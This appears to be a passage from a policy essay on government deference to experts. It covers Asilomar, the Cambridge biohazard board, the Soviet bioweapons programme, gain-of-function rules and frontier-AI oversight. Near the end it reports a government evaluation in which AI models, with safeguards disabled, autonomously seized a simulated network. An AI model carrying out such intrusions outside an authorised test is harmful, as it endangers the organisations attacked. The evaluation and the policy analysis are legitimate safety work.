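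Critics see this as a way for scientists to keep control. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* summarises an argument by Susan Wright that scientists pushed social and ethical questions aside to win acceptance for the technology and persuade the public to leave control of it to them. According to a critique carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, the meeting's main legacy was this model of self-regulation rather than any specific rule.

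The organisers' defenders largely accept that the agenda was narrowed, but think this was necessary. One of the few non-scientists at Asilomar later brought many of its leaders back for a 25th anniversary reunion. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he recalls a consensus at the reunion that the original conference had succeeded only because the organisers restricted it to safety. This seems right for a four-day meeting, since nobody was likely to settle the ethics of human gene editing in that time and laboratories were waiting to restart their experiments.

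What followed is harder to defend, since no comparable meeting took up the questions Asilomar left out. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend safety rules to private laboratories, but scientists lobbied against them and the bills failed.

The choice of experts also affected the discussion of safety. Most participants at Asilomar were molecular biologists, who knew how to move genes but did not specialize in how epidemics start. Specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. If more of them had been at Asilomar, the first rules might have been less strict.

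The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued those rules in June 1976. It sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, from P1 for the least hazardous work to P4 for the most. It also required universities to set up local safety committees and banned some experiments. But the rules were conditions of funding, so companies that took no federal money could ignore them. NIH also had a conflict of interest because it promoted the research it regulated, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both built and oversaw nuclear weapons.

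People at the time compared recombinant DNA research to nuclear physics. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had helped to found, discussed the research under the heading "Splitting atoms and transplanting genes" in its April 1976 newsletter, *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research*.

None of the accidents that the biologists feared is known to have happened. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, came to see the episode as an overreaction. He may have been right about the danger, but the precautions held research back fairly little. The initial pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. The rules themselves have lasted much longer. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy that would replace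 them, cover all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

### The citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, with the second-highest level of containment, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was already suspicious of the university and held public hearings that summer.

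At the second hearing the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work needing P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The council also set up a nine-person Experimentation Review Board, whose members included a physician, a nun and a structural engineer. Several members worked in public health, but none was a research scientist.

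The board met about twice a week for several months. It questioned scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial, with supporters and opponents cross-examining each other and board members acting as the jury. Because the research was public and the experts disagreed openly, the board could apply Goldman's test of how well experts answer each other. Churchill, by contrast, heard about the bomb almost entirely from Cherwell.

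In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH rules, with some extra conditions. According to The Harvard Crimson, the board took several of these conditions from reports by other groups that had studied the subject. The council then passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that Cambridge went beyond NIH by requiring safety training and by adding laboratory technicians, who do much of the handling and so face much of the risk, to the universities' safety committees.

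Wald opposed the research and his Harvard colleague Matthew Meselson supported it, but both praised the board. Wald told the Crimson that the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself". Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, set up in Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centres, although some scientists had feared that the rules would drive researchers away. Clear rules may even have helped, since a company could find out what the city required before building.

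The board had limits too. The city had asked it only whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, which was nearly as narrow a question as the one at Asilomar. Its members had an easier task than Roosevelt or Truman because they could wait six months without worrying that a rival would get ahead. They proposed that oversight continue after their own work ended, and the city created a standing Biohazards Committee. Dahl (1977), in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*, reported that three former board members were advising the committee that December on how to monitor the research.

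### Ovchinnikov and the Soviet programme

Soviet scientists attended Asilomar. Ten months earlier, their government had founded Biopreparat to develop biological weapons with modern genetics.

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. It was massively expanding this work just as it signed the treaty banning such weapons, according to the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012), as summarised in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his late thirties and a rising figure in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, seems to have made the case for the expansion. By later accounts, he told the leadership in about 1972 that the new molecular biology could produce much better weapons, and he convinced Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party's general secretary.

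Ovchinnikov clearly stood to gain from the decision. Stalin had let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics, and Soviet biology was still far behind the West when Ovchinnikov went to Brezhnev. Military money could pay for the laboratories, foreign journals and equipment that his field lacked. He was well qualified to tell Brezhnev what biologists could do with genes, but not whether germ weapons would be useful in a war.

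Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in written testimony, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), that the programme's scientists wanted hardier germs that could defeat vaccines and antibiotics and escape detection. He added that nearly every line of research after 1972 continued something already visible in the older programme. Ovchinnikov was therefore offering the military a new way to get what it already wanted, which probably made him easier to believe.

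The American government had heard the opposite advice. Meselson, the biologist who later supported the research in Cambridge, had urged Richard Nixon's administration to give up biological weapons, partly because they might become a cheap way for weaker countries to threaten the United States. Nixon renounced them in 1969. He could follow the advice without giving up much because he already had a large nuclear arsenal, although Brezhnev also had one.

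Some of the Soviet story is documented. An order of 24 April 1974 created Biopreparat within the civilian microbiology industry, and in June Biopreparat took over existing plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, show that senior officials in the late 1980s knew about the programme and discussed how to hide it from foreign inspectors.

The evidence for what Ovchinnikov told Brezhnev is weaker. It comes mainly from people who worked in the programme, many of whom had heard about the high-level decisions from military colleagues. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for America in 1992, wrote a well-known memoir, as did Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist who stayed in Russia. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and gave Western governments their first detailed inside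 account. All three could describe their own work with authority, but none was in the room with Brezhnev. The existence of the programme is therefore much better established than Ovchinnikov's part in starting it.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. It came into force in March 1975, and from then on Biopreparat's weapons work was a plain violation. The convention has no inspection system, so other governments had no regular way to find out.

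American deception may have made the Soviet germ warfare programme larger. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that US intelligence fed Moscow false stories of a secret American programme that had survived Nixon's ban. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet general working for the Americans. The Soviet leadership stepped up its efforts in January 1973, at about the time the stories arrived. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say only that the deception "may have" caused the huge expansion of anthrax production. If it did, Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake to Beria, who in the 1940s suspected that true reports about the atomic bomb were a trick.

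No citizens' board could question Ovchinnikov, and no journal could print an objection. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the work continued. A team led by Meselson later mapped where the victims had been and found that most were downwind of the laboratory. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military was responsible.

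### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new properties. Supporters say it helps identify which natural viruses might start a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start one.

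NIH had funded both teams, but the government's biosecurity advisers did not examine the results until the teams were trying to publish them. The advisers first asked the journals to leave out important details, then changed their minds after seeing revised papers. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012 that lasted about a year. It resembled the pause of 1974, except that the controversial experiments had already taken place.

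In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other dangerous material, the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten. The Verge Today (2017) reported that NIH lifted the pause three years later, when a new review process was ready.

Under the 2017 process, a panel at the health department examined proposals for research that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. It examined only about three projects in its first few years, partly because the definition was narrow and few laboratories do such work. But the panel saw only what the funding agency chose to refer to it, and NIH did not refer a grant that supported bat coronavirus research in Wuhan because its staff judged the work fell outside the definition. The government also kept the reviewers'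 names secret, so outsiders could not judge how independent they were.

Joe Biden's administration wrote a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of using "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

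The White House missed its own deadline by nearly eleven months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The suspension continued in the meantime, and Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) puts the number of paused projects at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which is an odd main target for a policy meant to prevent pandemics because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

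### Where the policy stands in December 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 28 July 2026. It identifies seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, and bans federal funding for work that seeks any of them, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society. Earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent.

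Work that might produce such an outcome goes to a single review body for the whole government. The government must name its members, who must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must report publicly every year. Agencies must send it both the statements in which researchers admit a possible danger and those in which they say their work is harmless. It can audit up to a quarter of the statements that say the work is harmless. This is a clear improvement on a secret panel that saw only what the funders sent it, but the body can only make recommendations, and the funding agency still decides.

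Researchers also make the first judgement about their own proposals, and must put it in writing. The vague definitions make this difficult. A researcher must judge, for example, whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". If researchers or their universities break the rules, they can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to the article Huxiu republished. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, fears that the policy's broad categories will hamper the response to future outbreaks. Both concerns are reasonable, because cautious universities may drop useful work and careless researchers may decide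 that the definition doesn't cover theirs.

By early December 2026 the ban was government policy, but the system around it was still incomplete or very new. The review body was due by mid-October. One section of the policy required agencies to publish detailed guidance by mid-November, but another gave them until mid-January. It is unclear whether they met the earlier date. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* states that research flagged under the 2025 order will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

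The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, because covering them would require a new law. A related policy on companies that make DNA to order has the same gap. The White House issued it on 5 November, 15 months late, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, while other customers can still buy elsewhere. NIH's first recombinant DNA rules had the same limitation fifty years ago.

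### Who could stop the work?

| Case | Who raised the alarm | Who defined the risk | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1971–76 | Biologists in the field | Molecular biologists, then NIH | Researchers themselves, then NIH for work it funded |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | Local scientists and the mayor | The city, then a board without research scientists | The city council, for every laboratory in Cambridge |
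| Soviet weapons, from about 1972 | Defectors, many years later | Party leaders and the military, advised by Ovchinnikov | The party leadership |
| Dangerous pathogens, 2011–25 | Other scientists, often after the work was done | Mainly federal officials and funding agencies | The government, for work it funded |
| Dangerous pathogens, since May 2025 | Scientific critics and politicians | The White House, with researchers applying its definition first | Funding agencies, for work they fund |

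The biologists of 1974 did better than the nuclear physicists partly because their circumstances were easier. Their work was public and they were not at war. They could also pause their own experiments, while Szilard could only petition a government that had already taken over his experiments. In the Soviet case, biologists worked on the same science under conditions much like those of the bomb projects, and they did no better than the physicists.

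Scientists who warn about their own field, as some AI researchers now do, tend to warn about the part of it they know. Berg's committee considered laboratory accidents but not weapons. A full debate on weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped Biopreparat, since its leaders were already ignoring a treaty, but it might have led Western governments to ask sooner what the Soviet Union was doing with the new biology.

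Cambridge is the best of these examples of laypeople judging a technical risk. Its board had time, heard opposing experts and advised a council that could enforce its recommendations. The American reviewers of pathogen research have had far more expertise, but from 2017 they often did not see the proposals that critics most wanted them to examine.

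## Why does this happen, and do the same causes operate in AI?

Churchill, Truman, Perón and Brezhnev governed under very different systems, but each approved research he could not judge for himself. Accounts tend to attribute such decisions to one or more of five causes: reliance on one adviser, a cheap first step that becomes hard to reverse, fear of a rival, secrecy that excludes critics, and the habit of treating a new technology as a better version of an old one. None fits every case, and some apply to frontier AI much better than others.

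### One trusted adviser

A leader who cannot judge a technical argument can still judge people, so he chooses someone he trusts and takes that person's word. This works until the adviser is wrong, because the leader cannot tell. In 1941 Churchill took Cherwell's good advice to start work on the atomic bomb, but also his poor advice to keep the project British. Truman had many advisers on the hydrogen bomb, including a committee of eminent physicists and a divided commission, but still committed himself to a design nobody had properly checked.

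Snow's main evidence for the danger was the quarrel between Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann, later Lord Cherwell. They met in Berlin in 1908 as young scientists. Tizard went on to work inside the government. *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (The Harvard Crimson, 1960) reports that Lindemann entered politics from outside, through his social connections and his friendship with Churchill.

In 1934 Tizard became head of a committee on air defence, which soon put its hopes in radar, then unproven. The next year the government let Lindemann and Churchill, one of its leading critics in Parliament, examine the secret work. Lindemann favoured other devices, including bombs to drop on enemy aircraft, but his colleagues outnumbered and overruled him, as The Spectator recalled in its review of Snow's lectures.

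When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, he brought Lindemann with him. According to Snow's account, quoted in The Washington Times (2013), Tizard realised during a single conversation that his authority was over, and he resigned within three weeks. One normally tough man told Snow that Churchill and Lindemann had decided, "and who are we to say them nay?" People who complained to Churchill about Lindemann's influence got nowhere.

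### The bombing estimates

By 1942 Tizard and Lindemann disagreed about how much Britain should spend on bombing German cities. A study Lindemann had commissioned the year before found that fewer than a third of attacking aircraft came within five miles of their targets. Crews who could not hit a factory might still hit a town, and on 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short calculation of what bombing towns would achieve.

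Raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere suggested that one ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would carry three tons on each of about fourteen missions, or roughly 40 tons in its lifetime. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs, or 200,000 tons, fell on Germany's 58 largest towns, most of the 22 million people there would lose their homes. Lindemann had little doubt that this would break their spirit.

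Tizard replied on 15 April that he expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and that no more than a quarter of the bombs were likely to land on target. Those two changes alone reduce the 200,000 tons to 70,000. He warned that the War Cabinet could reach the wrong decision if it relied on the paper. Lindemann answered that he had done the sums for the prime minister's benefit, not for statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic anyway.

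Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard* repeats the usual figures. Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate was five times too high, Blackett thought six, and the postwar bombing survey found it was ten times too high. These ratios are hard to interpret because the forecast could have failed for several reasons. Lindemann could have been wrong about what bombs do, factories could have built fewer bombers than expected, or commanders could have sent them to other targets.

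His claim about morale had less evidence behind it. Nine days after his minute, J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, who had studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham, reported that they had found anxiety, but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. Churchill could not easily tell that his adviser had gone beyond the evidence.

Lindemann did not start the bombing of cities, and Britain would probably have continued it without him, although Snow tells this as a story about one man's hold over a prime minister. The order for area bombing dates from 14 February 1942, six weeks before Lindemann's minute, and the Air Staff had already calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. The air force's leaders were delighted with his paper because others in the high command wanted to take resources away from them. The Cabinet also asked a High Court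 judge to weigh the competing arguments, and he doubted that Germany could stand 12 to 18 months of heavy bombing if the Soviet Union held out on land.

Snow's sources also favored Tizard. He told his Harvard audience that Tizard's family, who were his friends, had given him all of Tizard's papers. The New York Review of Books found his excitement about power romantic, at times even "novelettish". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow replied that critics who argued about the personal controversy had missed his point. He was worried about the position Lindemann held.

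On that point the radar dispute supports Snow better than the bombing dispute does. In 1935 Lindemann faced a committee that could outvote him, and his poor judgement did little harm, but from 1940 nobody could overrule him in that way. He was often right, too. Ruane recounts that before Britain's first atomic test in 1952, Churchill asked him "Pop or flop?" and he correctly answered "Pop". A single adviser does not necessarily give worse advice than a committee, but his errors are likely to last longer.

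No government today depends on one person to tell it about AI, since companies, academics and critics all compete for its attention. But the heads of frontier AI companies have a different kind of individual power. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares them to an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Each of them could also make a decision that harms millions, although the harm would come later, when others misused a model the company had released. Unlike Lindemann, who had to persuade Churchill before anything happened, a company head can often release a model without persuading any minister.

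### A cheap first step

The first approval usually costs little, because researchers ask only to find out whether something can work. By the time they know, buildings and careers depend on the project, and anyone who wants to stop it has to justify the wasted money and effort. American spending on the atomic bomb grew from $6,000 in early 1940 to about $1.8 billion. Truman went from a study of the hydrogen bomb's feasibility to an all-out effort in about five weeks, long before the study had established whether the bomb was feasible.

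But governments sometimes did stop. Britain had planned to spend in steps, and it abandoned its own separation plants at fairly little cost. The United States eventually dropped the X-ray laser. Small steps are probably most dangerous when nobody has decided in advance what result would justify stopping.

Governments largely missed the cheap first step in frontier AI because private investors paid for it. Stopping now would be much more expensive than in the nuclear cases. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) repeats his colleague Esteban Actis's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis went further on social media, writing that halting the AI boom would bring down the American economy. That second claim is a guess, but a minister who wanted to slow AI development would have to consider shareholders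 and lenders, whom Roosevelt could ignore.

### Fear of a rival

If an enemy might get a weapon first, there seems to be no time to check the researchers' claims. In March 1942 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to hurry, although neither of them had tried to find out how far the Germans had got. American officials made a similar mistake after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957. They predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred by 1961 at the latest, and rushed to build their own. In 1961, when the United States had about forty, they learned that the Soviet Union had four.

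Leaders can defer badly without fearing that they are behind a rival. Perón was not trying to catch up with anyone when he paid for Richter's reactor. A real rival also does not always make leaders hurry. Stalin's spies told him about the American bomb for years, but he did not commit himself until after Hiroshima.

Fear of a rival clearly influences AI policy. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, complains that this reasoning makes any restraint on those companies look unpatriotic. Officials can check whether their fear is justified more easily than Roosevelt could, because they can buy and test much of what a rival has built,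 though they know far less about what it has not yet released.

The fear can be dangerous even when it is accurate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises a mathematical model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues. In the model, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending more on safety can increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

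### Secrecy that removes critics

When a government restricts who may know about a project, most of the people left to judge it are working on it. Szilard thought this secrecy delayed the correction of obvious mistakes in the Manhattan Project by months. Secrecy also helped Richter hide how little he had achieved. But Reagan continued his missile defence programme even after reviewers published long, detailed criticisms of it.

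Hatz shows that researchers who apply this history to AI disagree about secrecy. Grace found that Szilard's attempt to keep fission research out of the journals had limited success at best, though it probably made physicists more aware of how others could use their work. Ord is more sceptical, because Soviet spies got into Los Alamos. He expects that rivals would learn a leading AI project's key ideas and stay close behind. A developer who planned to leave safety research until just before the decisive breakthrough would have very little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy can do harm by damaging discussion inside organisations and trust between them.

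AI companies keep secrets mainly for commercial reasons, and their secrecy limits criticism less than it did in the earlier cases. Anyone can use their products, so unfriendly experts can publish the faults they find. Secrecy is again a barrier to criticism with unreleased models, because a company's own staff know most about them and outsiders see them only by invitation.

### A better version of an old thing

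How people classify a new technology influences which officials hear about it and what those officials ask. In 1941, for example, the American academy's reviewers treated the atomic bomb as a more concentrated explosive and asked only the questions they would ask about an explosive.

The Institute for Advanced Study essay recalls that Churchill told four million readers of the *News of the World* in the 1930s that people might soon harness nuclear energy, even though his later remark about existing explosives sounds like the same mistake. The Interim Committee is a clearer exception, because its members recommended dropping the bomb on Japan without warning soon after Stimson told them it was more than a new weapon.

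An official who thinks of AI as a better search engine, or as more office software, is making this kind of mistake. In *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, Ferguson (2026) accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision about AI, though he also thinks young technologists exaggerate its benefits. People who treat AI as a new kind of nuclear weapon may be making the same mistake with a more frightening comparison. Gibbons writes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the nuclear comparison seems to have prevailed.

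### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that would remain even if leaders had many good advisers and no secrets. Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. Later the effects are obvious, but industries and habits have formed around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this, and he wanted governments to prefer decisions they could correct cheaply if wrong.

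The atomic bomb does not fit his account of early ignorance very well. Frisch and Peierls foresaw deterrence in 1940, when the British programme consisted of little more than their memorandum. Bohr and Anderson foresaw an arms race more than a year before Hiroshima. People close to the government knew of these consequences, but the leaders did not act on that knowledge.

Control became harder later, though not steadily. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the shock of the bomb made bold ideas respectable for a while. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered giving an international organisation control of uranium and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. These plans failed, but most governments could discuss them only after they had seen the bomb's power.

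The biologists of the 1970s came close to doing what Collingridge later advised. They paused, resumed under strict rules, and relaxed the rules as evidence of safety came in. AI developers would find this harder. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot get them back, and Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this. AI developers also start out knowing less, because they discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. AI has moved so quickly that a government may learn what a system does only shortly before businesses depend on it.

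### Did the scientists have any influence?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, examines how Szilard, Bohr and others tried to influence policy. The scientists wanted more say in how the Manhattan Project was run. They also tried to stop Truman from using the bomb on Japan, to convince his government that the Soviet Union would soon have its own, and to bring about international control. The study concludes that they failed at all of these, although they had prestige, good arguments and access to powerful people.

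Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, quotes Burja and Lerangis's conclusion that to affect decisions reliably "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts the weaker claim that anyone who wants influence needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

Roosevelt and Churchill relied heavily on scientists to judge whether a bomb was feasible. The failures that Burja and Lerangis describe mostly concern what to do with the bomb or who should run the work, so their account is largely compatible with that reliance.

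Leaders may have thought that physicists knew no more about diplomacy than anyone else, though Churchill rejected the same advice from Anderson. Leaders probably also accept expert advice more readily when it offers them something they want, or when they give up little by following it, as Nixon did with Meselson's advice on germ weapons. Wartime leaders wanted a new weapon but did not want to tell Stalin about it.

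The biologists of 1974 are an exception that supports Burja and Lerangis, because they got their pause by being the decision-makers in their own laboratories. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a deep moral and political responsibility. Both views can be right if scientists have most of their influence before they do the work, since the physicists could have refused to build a bomb but could only make requests once they had built it.

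In frontier AI, some of the people who understand the technology best also run the companies, so they have the decision-making power that Szilard lacked. Most have used it to keep building. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people continue with a technology that they think might destroy civilisation. He searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the physicists' reasons and found them "eerily similar" to arguments that AI developers make today. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is feasible, someone will almost certainly build it. If so, a developer who stopped alone would do little to prevent it, even one who runs a company.

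### In defence of deference

No leader could have mastered the physics. A president who insisted on understanding the bomb before approving it would have had to learn from the experts, and in May 1941 Compton's review was still wrong about which neutrons a bomb needed. Churchill deferred to Cherwell partly because he took science seriously. The physicist R. V. Jones, whom Ruane quotes, thought Churchill was the only politician who valued science and technology at close to their true worth.

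Approving the work was also a good bet. Cherwell's gloomier estimate was two to one against success, or a one-in-three chance. The whole American programme eventually cost about nine days of the country's war spending. At those odds, a leader who had known the true price should still have approved the work if he thought the bomb was worth more than 27 days of that spending.

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941, although Germany never came close to building one. *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), a post on the Restricted Data blog, explains that the Manhattan Project's publicists played up the race after Hiroshima because it made for good drama and seemed to justify the American effort. But the scientists who had lobbied for the project did believe Germany was a serious competitor. Leaders can fairly claim they acted on the best information they had, but they can't fairly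 claim they tried hard to improve it.

Hindsight also affects which decisions historians study. They remember those that produced a terrible weapon or an absurd failure, and pay less attention to ministers who trusted researchers and got something useful. The decision to develop radar in Britain had several of the supposed causes of bad decisions. A few enthusiasts persuaded the government to back an unproven idea in secret, starting with a small sum, because they feared Germany. Yet Snow thought Tizard's part in Britain's survival in 1940 was as great as anyone's, and hardly anybody calls radar a failure of oversight. Without a list of all the confident proposals that governments have accepted and refused, nobody can say how often deference goes wrong.

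These arguments justify deference about feasibility much better than they justify ignorance of the consequences. The Foreign Office did not need to understand fission to think about an arms race with the Soviet Union, and the study that Anderson proposed in 1944 would have required almost nothing of Churchill.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Most of the evidence so far comes from nuclear weapons, and AI differs from them in ways that may matter more than the similarities. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. The works also list many differences. AI is software, so inspectors have no equivalent of uranium to measure. It has developed faster, with private companies in the lead, and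 there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is still useful because it supplies ideas such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan for AI that locked in one country's advantage would probably look just as unfair to that country's rivals.

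The review is better evidence of how people use the nuclear comparison than of whether they should, because Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Someone who thought the comparison worthless would be unlikely to write one. Some of the writers included also acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case.

In the autumn of 2026, Gibbons wrote that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. She wants the US government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. She quotes an argument that nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

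Tooze objects to historical analogies more generally. He thinks people reach for them when they are uncertain and choose ones with a tolerable ending, so they talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. In his Financial Times article, he stresses that AI grew out of the private sector, from search engines and advertising, and writes that its makers are not "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls".

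Tooze's complaint about comfort is a weak objection to people who study the nuclear decisions as failures, but his point about money is important. Roosevelt could set limits on Bush because the government was paying. When a company develops AI with investors' money, it may not need the government's approval. A government that also never asks about the work is neglecting it rather than deferring to researchers.

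Governments can judge AI more easily than a secret weapon because some AI products are public. A minister can try a chatbot herself, whereas Churchill could not try an atomic bomb. But her experience may mislead her, because using a model to draft letters reveals little about what a skilled attacker could do with it, or about a more capable model that the company has not released.

AI has many uses, which makes its consequences much harder to foresee. An atomic bomb does one main thing, and Frisch and Peierls could work out much of its political importance from that. AI does different things in a hospital, a bank and an army, so a leader has no single consequence to understand or department to consult. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and highlighted the difference between governing physical and non-physical things. Several of the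 works Hatz reviewed propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, because chips are physical and governments can count them.

AI developers' warnings about their own technology have only a partial nuclear parallel. Szilard and Bohr warned the government that America could not keep the atomic bomb to itself, but Groves, who ran the project, expected the American lead to last twenty years. Some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while raising money to build more powerful models, whereas the biologists of 1974 paused their own research. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful, and it may hope that new rules would hurt smaller competitors more than itself. An official has good reason to be suspicious of such a warning, but not to dismiss it, since Szilard had lobbied for the bomb himself and his warning proved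 correct.

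## How do governments learn what frontier AI can do?

Governments learn about unreleased AI models mainly from the companies that build them, much as Roosevelt learned about the atomic bomb from Vannevar Bush. Officials can check what companies tell them by testing models, requiring reports by law, reading outside assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By December 2026 governments had tried all four, but most of the arrangements were less than two years old.

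### What companies volunteer

AI companies usually publish some of their own test results when they release a major model. Officials hear about an unreleased model only if the company decides to tell them, which it can do even during training.

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and describe the commitments as voluntary. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and says the United States will keep to self-regulation.

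*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company has now agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, when a committee of independent board members should also meet to review compliance. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the dated commitments requires a company to send its findings to the government.

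Companies also have more reason to announce a startling new ability than to describe a test that went out of control.

### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government. On 1 December 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about a test in which it had the two OpenAI models attack its hardest simulated company network. Both took over the network without human help in every run they completed, although the institute had not planted any weakness for them to find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

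The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The test therefore does not show how well the models would do against a well-defended company. But it is exoteric evidence in Goldman's sense, because a minister who knows nothing about computing can understand that a model took over a network and that its predecessor could not.

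Such results go out of date quickly. No model beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April, so a minister relying on the spring results would have badly underestimated the autumn models. The institute also depends on companies for access and can find only the dangers it thinks to test for. People were already using GPT-6 Astra when the report came out, though the institute may have briefed ministers earlier.

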